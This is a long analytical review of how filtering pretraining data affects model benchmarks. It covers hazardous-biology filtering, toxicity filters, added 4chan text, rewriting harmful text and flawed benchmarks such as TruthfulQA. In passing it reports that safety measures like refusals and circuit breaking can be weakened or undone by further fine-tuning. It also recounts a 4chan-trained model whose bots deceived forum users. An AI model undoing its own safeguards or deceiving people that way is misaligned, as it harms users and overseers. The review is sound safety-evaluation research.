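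But cloze scoring also misses some knowledge, because a model may have learned a fact and still assign a low probability to the examiner's phrasing of it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger model of similar size, scored 72.43% on the full multiple-choice test and only 46.28% on the cloze version. So a model that scores near chance on the cloze version may still have some knowledge of biology that is too weak for the test to detect.

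The filtered models might also have done badly because they had seen fewer exams in training. The exam practice that raised the LAMBADA scores was meant to test this. On the 868 questions, it raised the baseline from 43.55% to 45.62% and the weakly filtered model from 33.87% to 35.83%. The gap stayed close to 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

Neither scoring method requires the model to write its own answer. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) notes that most tests of removed abilities use multiple choice and few use open questions. A would-be attacker would ask open questions, so these scores are indirect evidence of both what the model knows and how dangerous it is.

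### Anthropic's relative score

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Their filter targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored each document for harmfulness, and they removed those above a threshold. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of documents.

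To compare tests with different levels of difficulty, they measured how much of the baseline's advantage over guessing survived:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance level) / (baseline accuracy − chance level).

At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. With a chance level of 25%, the relative score is

(30.8 − 25)/(33.7 − 25) = 5.8/8.7 ≈ 0.67,

so the model lost a third of its measured knowledge. The same result is a drop of 2.9 percentage points, or 9% of the raw accuracy. The one-third figure is the most meaningful of these if a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, because the relative score is then the fraction of the known answers that survived.

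Dividing by a small number also magnifies errors. Chen and colleagues give both accuracies with a margin of ±0.4 points but do not explain what the margin covers. The choice of questions alone produces a standard error of more than 0.7 points, even on the full WMDP. If both scores have independent errors of that size, the loss of one third has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. In that case, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth to a half. Comparing the results question by question would narrow this range.

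Here is the same formula applied to the models in Deep Ignorance, with 1 meaning no loss and 0 meaning a score no better than guessing:

| Test | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| WMDP-Bio, shortcut items | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| WMDP-Bio, other questions | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| MMLU | 0.91 | 0.99 |

As a relative score, the strong filter's 1.71-point drop on MMLU becomes a loss of 9% of the baseline's advantage over guessing, which sounds much worse. A developer who reports the hazardous test as a relative score and the general test in points would therefore make the filter look more precise than it is. Chen and colleagues used relative scores for both tests. The formula also depends on the right floor. A model with no knowledge can score far above 25% on the shortcut items, so the ratio there reflects both knowledge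 and skill at spotting cues.

For prose and code, Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They converted it with

relative score = 2 − (filtered perplexity / baseline perplexity),

so a 5% rise in perplexity gives 0.95. This puts "no change" at 1 on every test, but below 1 the scales don't match. A score of 0.95 on prose means slightly worse prediction of every word, whereas 0.95 on MMLU means one known answer in twenty gone.

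### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold removes more documents, including harmless ones that resemble the target. Chen and colleagues expected this to damage neighbouring subjects first, so they tested the chemistry and biology questions of MMLU separately. Overly aggressive filtering did the most harm in those subjects, as they expected. They compared their filters by how much hazardous knowledge each removed for a given loss of ordinary science knowledge.

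One filter failed this comparison. In a test on artificial documents, the best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. The documents were Claude's answers to WMDP questions, as harmful examples, and to MMLU science questions, as harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training corpus, so a much smaller fine-tuned model did the first pass and a prompted classifier checked what it had flagged. Filtering with this combination slightly raised the score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. The second check may not have helped because real web pages are much less tidy than the artificial documents. Chen and colleagues used the small fine-tuned classifier alone.

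None of the harmless tests showed a significant drop at their chosen threshold. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, for the same reasons as in Deep Ignorance. Also, if they chose the threshold after seeing the results, they would tend to pick one where chance had lowered the WMDP score and raised the others. A second pair of models trained at the same threshold would show how much of the result was luck.

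Mathematics was the exception to the smooth trade-off. Filtering lowered the maths score at some thresholds and raised it at others. If the removed documents had taught mathematics, the score should have fallen steadily as the filter became stricter. The mixed results look more like variation between training runs, though they could hide a small real effect.

Methods other than filtering also face the trade-off with neighbouring subjects. *DETER* (2026) trains small models, of up to about a billion parameters, to suppress medical knowledge during pretraining, and the models also know less about other biology as a result. Restricting the suppression to the medical words within each document reduces this spillover, but it also makes the medical knowledge easier to restore by fine-tuning. A model's knowledge of medicine seems to overlap with its knowledge of other biology.

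### Whether the removed text taught the answers

A drop on WMDP is easiest to interpret if the model learned the answers from the documents that the developer removed. Li and colleagues, who wrote WMDP, released collections of documents with the questions, and the biology collection includes the papers they drew the biology questions from. O'Brien and colleagues took their blocklist from that biology collection. WMDP-Bio is therefore a favourable test of their filter, and the model may have lost less of the related knowledge that those papers do not cover.

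The link may be much weaker for cybersecurity. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) searched the matching collection for words of at least seven characters from each correct answer, excluding common words. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions, but for only 46.1% of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

A document can share a word with a question without teaching the answer, so Hu and colleagues read five of the cybersecurity matches. In four, the document used the word in an unrelated sense. In the fifth, it taught a pattern from which a model could work out the answer. On this basis, they estimate that the collection teaches roughly 10–15% of WMDP-Cyber.

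Five questions are far too few for such an estimate. One success in five is compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 72%, so the share of questions could be anywhere from almost none to a third. The five were also the first matches in the list, not a random sample. A fifth of 46.1% is 9%, which is slightly below the reported range. The search could also miss real links, since many technical answers are short acronyms or numbers. Nobody has read the biology matches in the same way, so the finding doesn't carry over to WMDP-Bio.

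Hu and colleagues also had to explain why their own unlearning method, which targets the specific content of a set of documents, lowered the WMDP-Cyber score by only about 3 to 5 points. If the model never learned most of the answers from those documents, forgetting the documents could not lower the score much more. Li and colleagues' method, RMU, instead disturbs the model's internal processing of hazardous topics and lowers the score much further. Hu and colleagues argue that this is partly because RMU damages the model's handling of the whole field.

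The argument is plausible even though the estimate is shaky. One of the five questions requires predicting the output of a short program. This takes careful reading of code, which a model can learn from any programming textbook. A model that can no longer do this has lost a general skill, and that loss counts as collateral damage even though the question comes from a test of hazardous knowledge. A filter could also remove every document in the collection and barely change the score. On WMDP-Cyber, a large drop may therefore be a worse result than a small one.

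### The cost to legitimate users

An "intended" loss is one the developer aimed for, but users may see it differently. A vaccine researcher who asks a filtered model about viral genetics gets a worse answer. O'Brien and colleagues describe the WMDP-Bio questions themselves as harmless, and chose them because they relate to more dangerous knowledge. A medical student would want some of the answers the model lost.

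The loss to legitimate users may also grow as models improve. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), an earlier study by Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering lowers performance on the removed subject more in larger models. A larger model would have learned more from the removed documents, so both the safety gain and this loss increase.

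Filtering can remove facts from a model while leaving most of its ability to understand them when they appear in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the hazardous collection. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they scored just below the baseline.

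How much this helps a researcher depends on what the test demands. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, which would make it largely a reading test. But Claude was told to write questions that also require solid background knowledge, so the filtered models may have done more than look up a sentence. Either way, the models were given the right abstract. Scientists often need a model to identify which paper matters or to connect several, and the experiment did not test that.

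The same ability is a weakness if an attacker can supply the papers. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing when it meets a hazardous topic, made models fail even when given the abstract. It protects against this route, but it would also stop a legitimate researcher from using the model to read virology papers, so it restricts such users more than filtering alone does. It is also easy to undo, since further training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored the knowledge.

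O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users only. Another option is to confine the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model's parameters during training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that one training run then produces two models, a complete one for trusted users and one with that part removed for everyone else. Neither arrangement works for a model that anyone can download, because its developer cannot control who gives it the papers, and releasing the complete version would give everyone the sensitive knowledge.

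## When useful ability goes out with the unwanted text

Papers on virology are fairly easy to separate from the rest of the web. Insults, slurs and sexual content are harder to separate because they also appear in novels, court reports, history pages and ordinary arguments. A filter for toxic text therefore removes a lot of text that a developer would like to keep, and a lower score afterwards may reflect a loss of useful ability.

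Researchers have proposed three ways that filtering training data could remove useful ability along with the unwanted text. The filter may remove harmless documents by mistake. It may also narrow the range of topics and styles in the training text, because rude or explicit language is much more common in some kinds of writing than in others. Finally, a model trained on little abusive text may be worse at recognising abuse, which matters to anyone who wants to use the model to moderate a forum.

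### What happened when Google filtered C4

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment on toxicity filters in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on different versions of two public text collections, C4 and the Pile. C4 consists of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The Pile combines web pages with books, code, scientific papers and other sources.

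Their toxicity filter used Perspective, a classifier that scores a text from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be toxic. They tried five thresholds, removing every document that scored above each one. They also tried the reverse, removing the documents with the lowest scores. A separate quality filter removed the pages that looked least like Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.

To test question answering, they fine-tuned each model on one set of questions and then tested it on 27 sets from different fields, scoring each answer by how much its words overlapped with the reference answer. They also measured how well the models detected toxic posts and how often they wrote toxic text themselves. These are the changes for C4, in per cent of the score of the model trained on all of it:

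| Documents removed | Text kept | Question answering | Detecting toxicity | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.6 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.3 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.1 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
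| Lowest quality, light filter | 91% | +2.7 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| Lowest quality, heavy filter | 46% | +0.9 | +1.8 | +9.6 |

The table shows relative changes, not percentage points, judging by the raw scores the paper gives for detecting toxicity. With the strictest filter, those scores fall by an average of 4.6 points, or 5.2%. If the question-answering figures are also relative, a model that scored 50 would lose about 1.4 points with the same filter.

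The figures above come from the full results in the paper's appendix, which differ slightly from its main table. The main table gives +1.7 for removing the least toxic text, +2.5 for the light quality filter, and −2.7 for the toxicity threshold of 0.5, where the appendix has −2.1. The row for 0.5 seems to combine two filters by mistake, since some of its figures match the appendix's results for 0.5 and others match those for 0.3.

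Longpre and colleagues trained each version only once, so any one of these changes could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is less likely to be. Question answering gets worse with each stricter toxicity threshold, and if the threshold made no difference, five scores would fall in exactly that order only one time in 120. Toxicity detection gets worse in the same order on both C4 and the Pile.

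The losses also differ by field. At a threshold of 0.5, scores fell by 4.2% on questions based on Wikipedia, 3.3% on biomedical questions and 2.4% on questions from the web, but by only 0.3% on common sense questions. These breakdowns are noisier than the average. Common sense scores rose by 2.9% at a threshold of 0.9 and fell by 0.9% at 0.7, probably by chance.

### Why having less text doesn't explain it

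Having less text to learn from is unlikely to explain the filtered models' losses, though Longpre and colleagues mention it as a possible cause. Every model trained for 88,064 steps on 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 185 billion tokens. All of C4 is 226 billion tokens. The toxicity filter at 0.9 left 215 billion, the reverse filter about 208 billion and the light quality filter 205 billion, so all three models could train on the same amount of text as the unfiltered model without repeating any. Their question-answering scores still changed by −0.7%, +1.6% and +2.7%.

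Stricter filters forced only a little repetition. At a threshold of 0.3, the model made about 1.35 passes over the remaining text. The heavy quality filter left even less text, so the model trained on it made about 1.8 passes, and it still beat the baseline.

Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile, one at a time. Removing the books, which are 7% of the text, lowered question-answering scores by 2.8%, while removing the code, which is 19%, lowered them by 0.2%. Removing academic papers raised scores on academic questions by 2.2%, but removing the general web pages lowered them by 5.9%, probably because the web pages cover many of the same subjects in more varied language. These results also come from single runs, but the differences between sources are large compared with the effects of the toxicity filters.

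A smaller experiment, in Gao's *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), varied the strictness of a quality filter while keeping the amount of training text fixed. Gao trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 40 gigabytes of Common Crawl each. The filter used a classifier trained to distinguish raw web pages from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and treated similarity to the linked pages as a measure of quality. Stricter settings discarded more pages, from 41% to 93%, so Gao processed more of Common Crawl to make up the 40 gigabytes. Average accuracy on 13 tests first rose and then fell as the filter became stricter.

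Gao explains this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people select hard for it. The classifier could recognise the style of pages that Reddit users share. Selecting for that style removes a lot of junk at first, but stricter filtering also removes good writing in other styles. To check this, Gao trained a second classifier to recognise text that resembles books, and found that the share of such text stayed about level until the filter discarded roughly 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. Accuracy on LAMBADA, whose passages come from novels, also dropped, but only at even stricter settings. Because of this delay, the drop in accuracy could have other causes, though Gao suspects that the test passages differ from the books the classifier learned from.

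A toxicity score is an even worse guide to usefulness, because it wasn't designed to measure it. In the Longpre experiment, lighter filtering produced hardly any gain that a stricter filter could then lose. Tightening the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 removed another 15% of C4, all of it text that Perspective rated as more likely harmless than toxic.

### What else the filters remove

The documents that Perspective rates as highly toxic tend to be long, at 2.5 times the average length in C4 and 3.5 times in the Pile. Books account for much of this in the Pile. They have about four times the average amount of profanity and sexual content, and the quality classifier rates them nearly twice as high as the average document. A toxicity filter therefore removes a lot of long, well-edited prose, which could explain why scores fell when the most toxic documents were removed and rose when the least toxic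 ones were removed.

Filters also differ in whose lives they remove from the training text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted which mentions of real people disappeared. They sorted the people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that covers people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries. Here are the results for the five filters against harmful text and one quality filter, in per cent of mentions removed:

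| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list from the original C4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Reddit-linked pages | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

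Each of the five harm filters removed the largest share of mentions from one of the two groups of women, whereas the quality filter removed more mentions of men. Pornography partly explains the harm filters' effect on women. Among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Many developers would be happy to remove those sentences, but the word list also catches pages about health, law and art because it matches any use of "sex" or "nude", which were among its most frequent matches.

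Filtering with the C4 word list changes the balance of the text only slightly. Women make up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after. But Stranisci and Hardmeier counted single sentences, while the original C4 filter discarded a whole document if it contained one listed word. Filtering whole documents this way removed 21% of the text in Longpre and colleagues' version of C4. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not train any models, so they couldn't test whether the filtering lowers a benchmark score. If it does, questions about the people and topics that lost the most text would be a better way to detect the drop than a general exam.

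The filters they compared also differ widely in which sentences they mark as harmful. The profanity classifier marked only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier marked. How much useful ability a model loses when a developer removes "toxic text" therefore depends on which classifier the developer chose.

A second check, like the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, can restore some of the wrongly removed documents. O'Brien and colleagues report that adding this check generally reduced the harm to general knowledge but removed slightly less of the hazardous knowledge. This is consistent with wrongly removed documents causing part of the loss in general knowledge, although one run per filter is weak evidence for it.

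### Losing the ability to recognise abuse

The clearest loss in the Longpre experiment was in the model's ability to recognise toxic text. The score for this ability is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen toxic post above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. On the hardest round of DynaHate, a collection of posts that people wrote to fool hate-speech detectors, the strictest filter lowered the score from 84.2% to 75.6%. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, the score fell from 91.1% to 90.2%.

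Every model had first been trained further on labelled examples from the same test, but these examples did not make up for what the model had missed in pretraining, at least not on the harder posts. Developers filter out abuse so that a model will not write it, so losing the ability to detect abuse is a collateral loss.

The quality filters had the opposite effect, improving detection at most settings but also leading the resulting models to write more toxic text. A likely explanation is that quality filters keep harmful text at a higher rate than other text. Stranisci and Hardmeier's filter for similarity to Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the harm filters had flagged, which raised the share of harmful text by about a quarter. Longpre and colleagues used a different quality classifier, so the same may not be true of theirs.

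### Adding text from 4chan

If removing toxic text does harm, adding some might help. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by pretraining OLMo-1B models, which have about a billion parameters, on data that included posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They gave every model the same amount of clean text from C4 and added enough 4chan text to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

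They then compared the models on MMLU after the same number of training tokens:

| Share of 4chan text | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 31.2% | 31.5% | 32.1% | 32.4% | 32.8% | 31.4% |

Li and colleagues read this as a minimal effect. The rise of 1.6 points as the share of 4chan text grows to 20% is 2.9 standard errors, counting only the variation from the choice of questions. But they do not report how much the two seeds differed, and most of the gain disappears when the share reaches 25%. All the scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. If the models guessed whenever they did not know the answer, the one trained without 4chan text knew only about one answer in twelve, so there was little knowledge for 4chan text to damage.

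The other tests are more useful because the models did much better than chance on some of them. HellaSwag stayed at 48–49% and PIQA at 69–70% for every mixture. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 58% without 4chan text to 50% with 10% 4chan text, then rose to 57% with 20%, which looks like random variation. At these sizes, a moderate amount of 4chan text seems to do little harm to general ability. Detection of toxic statements improved steadily as the share of 4chan text grew, which agrees with Longpre and colleagues.

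Li and colleagues also propose a reason for the better detection. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so some of them must share. If each concept corresponds to a direction v in the model's internal space, with length 1, the overlap of concept i with the others is

max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j.

The overlap is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them or points the opposite way. In a toy model with twelve concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the concept became more common. A filter that makes toxicity rare in the training data could therefore leave the model with a less distinct representation of toxicity.

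To test this in the larger models, the team trained simple classifiers to tell toxic statements from harmless ones using the output of each attention head, one of the small units that carry information between words. With 25% 4chan text in the models' training data, the classifiers' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher, although the best heads improved more than the average.

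A sharper concept should also make toxicity easier to suppress. To suppress it, the team shifted the output of the 30 most accurate heads away from the toxic direction while the model was writing. Without this steering, the model with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, and the clean model scored 41.4. Weak steering lowered those scores to 16.3 and 36.3, respectively. It also made both models slightly, and equally, worse at predicting ordinary text.

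Strong steering lowered the toxicity score to 2.6 for the 4chan model and 19.8 for the clean model, but it harmed the 4chan model's prediction of ordinary text much more. That doesn't fit well with the idea that the 4chan model's concept of toxicity was cleanly separated from everything else. Still, for the same loss in prediction, the 4chan model was less toxic. It was also less toxic after a common form of fine-tuning on human or AI preferences, scoring 27.5 against the clean model's 38.9.

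### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

A developer who worries about losing facts can rewrite harmful text instead of removing it. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues scored web documents for safety from 0 (safe) to 5, then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. One model trained on the raw text and another only on documents scored 0. A third trained on data in which a language model had rewritten the moderately harmful documents to explain the risks and context. A fourth also trained on sample refusals and moral lessons made from the worst documents.

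The average score over nine standard tests was 42.8% for the raw text, 42.7% for safe text only, 43.5% with rewriting and 42.9% with everything. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe text risks a significant loss of factual coverage, but the 0.1-point drop from raw text to safe text is not evidence of such a loss.

TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, is probably the best place to look for such a loss. The score was 35.2% with raw text, 34.6% with only the safe text kept and 33.0% with the unsafe text rewritten. One of the paper's examples shows how rewriting can lose facts. The original page describes a postcard of lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child, and the part printed in the paper mentions neither the town nor the year. A model could learn from it that lynching was wrong without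 learning where or when these lynchings happened. Lost facts may explain the drop in score, but this is only a guess because there is just one score per version.

Removal did clearer harm to safety. After fine-tuning that included refusals, all the main models complied with fewer than 2% of harmful requests. Maini and colleagues then trained the models further on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals. Afterward, the model pretrained on raw text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one pretrained only on safe text complied with 43.8%. Rewriting the harmful text instead of removing it lowered the figure to 33.6%, and adding the refusals and moral lessons as well lowered it to 23.0%. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. The paper gives no range for repeat runs, so the 5-point rise is less certain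 than the larger drop to 23.0%.

### Do the results really conflict?

Longpre and Li agree on toxicity detection. On general ability, Longpre's team found losses after removing toxic text, while Li's team found almost no change after adding it. The two results are compatible if the effect is small. If filtering lowers scores by 2.7%, the worst average in the Longpre experiment, an MMLU score of 32% would fall by 0.9 points. The standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 0.6 points from the choice of questions alone, so Li's team could easily have missed an effect of that size.

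Li's team also added a different kind of text from what Longpre's team removed. 4chan threads consist of short, hostile posts, while the toxic part of C4 includes long documents with profanity somewhere in them, which probably teach a model more about the world. Li's team used C4 as its clean baseline, but Longpre's team had deliberately left out the word-list filter that C4's makers applied. The clean baseline in Li's experiment may therefore be close to a filtered condition in Longpre's.

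Maini and colleagues started from even cleaner text. Much of it came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Most of the pages they scored were already safe, so filtering removed little of value and couldn't have done much harm. Their models also scored only 27–29% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so that test could hardly have shown a loss.

Model size is the hardest difference to judge. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared raw Common Crawl text with five filtered versions of it, using models with 15 million parameters or more. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text, however long they trained. Models with about 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the raw text. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words the team had put in random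 order. The team suggests that a large model has room to process bad text separately, while in a small model bad text interferes with everything else.

This would mean that removing text helps less as models grow, and that losing whatever was useful in it becomes more visible. But Mohri and colleagues mostly measured how well the models predict text, and their filters target poor quality, not toxicity. They also applied each filter to the same small pool of 670 million tokens and trained for many passes, so a model trained with a strict filter saw the same small amount of text over and over. A developer with plenty of web text can replace what a filter removes. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would outperform text cleaned with one common filter only at around 10³⁰ computing operations, about two thousand times their figure for the largest existing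 training runs.

### Knowledge and propensity

These results contrast with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering removed most of the measurable knowledge of dangerous biology and lowered general scores only slightly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as toxicity. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, but it can't work out the details of a virus that are missing from its training data.

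Longpre and colleagues' results support a weaker version of this. Their filters did make models less likely to write toxic text. They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt, and with the strictest filter the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 41.8% to 19.8% for harmless prompts and from 84.6% to 55.0% for toxic ones. But that filter removed 39% of the text, and the model still wrote toxic text fairly often. The biology filters removed less than a tenth of the documents and brought scores close to chance when the prompt left out the answer options.

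The other two experiments fit the hypothesis better because they tested models after further training or steering. By then, the advantage of clean training text was gone or reversed in both. The clean model in the 4chan experiment was harder to make polite, and the model trained only on safe text in *Safety Pretraining* complied with more harmful requests.

However, toxicity is also partly a matter of knowledge. A moderator has to know which words are slurs and which innocent-looking phrases are code for something worse. The hypothesis predicts that a filter will remove this kind of knowledge quite well, and the drop on DynaHate suggests that it does. Filtering toxic text may therefore remove much of a model's ability to recognise abuse but leave a fair amount of its ability to write it, which is nearly the opposite of what the developer wanted.

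None of these studies compared the two kinds of target under the same conditions. The biology models were four to seven times larger than the toxicity models, and a list of technical terms is a far more precise filter than a toxicity score. A proper test would remove a narrow body of facts from one model's training data and the same amount of text showing a type of behaviour from another's, then fine-tune both models in the same way.

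### What would show a real loss

To show that a filter has removed a useful ability from a model, a team needs test items unrelated to the removed material. If a model gets a photosynthesis question wrong because slurs were filtered from its training data, it has clearly lost something useful. But a wrong answer may be an improvement when the answer marked correct repeats a slur or a stereotype.

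The loss should also appear in more than one test format. A model that does worse at choosing between lettered options, on cloze scoring, and at writing its own answer has probably lost more than practice with exams.

Finally, the team can put the needed text in the prompt. If the gap closes, as it nearly did for the biology models, the model lacks facts that a search tool could supply. If the gap remains, the filter has damaged the model's ability to read or reason, which is much harder to repair.

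Longpre and colleagues come closest to showing this kind of damage. Most of the tests in their Wikipedia group, such as SQuAD, normally come with a passage that contains the answer, and the group's scores still fell by about 4% with the two strictest toxicity filters. But they used one answer format and one training run per filter, and did not compare scores with and without the passages. Nobody else can make that comparison on the same models because the team could not release them.

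## When the benchmark rewards what the cleaning removes

A benchmark can favour unwanted material in four ways:

- Its marked answers are objectionable, so a model has to prefer something offensive to score.
- Its wording resembles the text that the filter removed. The answers may be harmless, but a model that has read less text of that kind predicts them less well.
- Its questions and answers leaked into the training data, and the filter removed some of the pages that contained them.
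- Its scoring pays for cheating, so a model trained not to cheat gives up points.

A model does not become less able when it stops earning points for offensive answers, leaked answers or successful cheats. A drop is harder to judge when the removed text resembles the text in the benchmark. If a filter removes books with swearing in them and the model gets worse at reading harmless novels, it has lost something useful.

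### The 4chan model that beat GPT-3

In 2022, the YouTuber and machine-learning expert Yannic Kilcher released a model that seemed to show that toxic text makes models more truthful. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) put the training data at 134.5 million posts. Ten bots running the model then wrote 30,000 posts on the board in two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of all posts there, and fooled many readers. Researchers objected that Kilcher had experimented on people without their consent, and Hugging Face restricted access to the model, which it hosted.

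Kilcher reported on GPT-4chan's description page that the model significantly outperformed GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. In a video, Kilcher said that training on 4chan "measurably leads to a more truthful model", but admitted that the benchmark might be at fault.

The lead was small. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, wrote that the model had "slightly outperformed" the others. Kilcher marked a difference as significant if it exceeded the standard errors, a lower bar than the usual two standard errors. The result came from the multiple-choice version of the test, where GPT-4chan picked the true answer 22.5% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 22.6%, so GPT-J, which GPT-4chan beat, must also have scored below chance.

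TruthfulQA makes this possible because of how Lin and colleagues built it. They wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and threw out most of those it got right. This left 437 questions, and they added 380 similar ones without testing them first. More than half of the test is therefore made up mostly of questions GPT-3 got wrong, which gives other models an advantage in comparisons with it. GPT-J played no part in the selection, but it had learned from similar text and made similar mistakes.

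Larger models were less truthful because they were better at learning what people commonly write. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was 17% less truthful than a version with 125 million parameters. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 said only "You smash a mirror", while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

On such a test, damaging a model can raise its score. Suppose a model scores s, random guessing scores c, and the damage replaces a share f of the model's answers with random guesses. The new score is

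(1 − f)s + fc = s + f(c − s),

which is higher than s whenever the model started below chance. Training on 4chan may have weakened GPT-J's memory of popular sayings without teaching it anything true. It may also have taught the model to distrust whatever most people believe, an attitude that Kilcher noticed in the posts.

Lin and colleagues also wrote control questions that would help distinguish damage from a gain in truthfulness. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these questions. The new model should do at least as well as GPT-J on the trivia if training on 4chan made it more truthful, and worse if the training only damaged it.

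A newer model had the opposite result. According to its description page, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, from 2026, is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that its developers trained further on more than two million threads from the same board. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 56.33 to 48.54 on that page. This score is the share of probability that the model gives to the true answers, so it isn't comparable with GPT-4chan's 22.5%.

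The model's scores also fell in mathematics, by 3.94 points on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and by 8.52 on a harder test. The developers suggest that conspiracy theories and satire made the model worse at choosing facts, but conspiracy theories are unlikely to have lowered its mathematics scores. More likely, the model lost some of its earlier knowledge while it was trained to write forum posts. That would fit both results, because GPT-J started below chance on TruthfulQA, so damage could raise its score, while Qwen 2.5 had more knowledge to lose.

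One model card is weak evidence, though. frzr-labs report a single training run, with no margins of error and no comparison model trained further on ordinary text. Their one gain in science, 1.22 points on GPQA, equals five or six questions out of 448. Both 4chan models were also trained on the forum after pretraining, whereas a filter removes such text before pretraining begins. Li and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of a filter by including 4chan text in pretraining, and they found little effect on general ability.

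### Offensive items in ordinary tests

Some bias tests would reward offensive answers if someone treated a higher score as better. On CrowS-Pairs, the score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype. frzr-labs report that Yotsuba's score rose from 66.49 to 68.87, and anyone who averaged it with the exam scores would count that rise as an improvement. TruthfulQA does not reward offensive answers, because the answers it marks as correct are true.

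The most direct evidence on mainstream tests of ability comes from *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025). The study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 validation questions of HellaSwag, and compared a sample of the model's judgements with those of human annotators. The model flagged 4.7% of the questions for ethical concerns. Most of these contained offensive expressions or descriptions of violence, and a few described sex, drug use or making weapons.

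That is about 470 questions, too few to explain a large drop. Accuracy on the flagged questions would have to fall by 21 points to lower the total score by one point. A model that went from 56% on them to guessing would lose about 1.5 points in total; 56% is close to the *Deep Ignorance* baseline's overall score.

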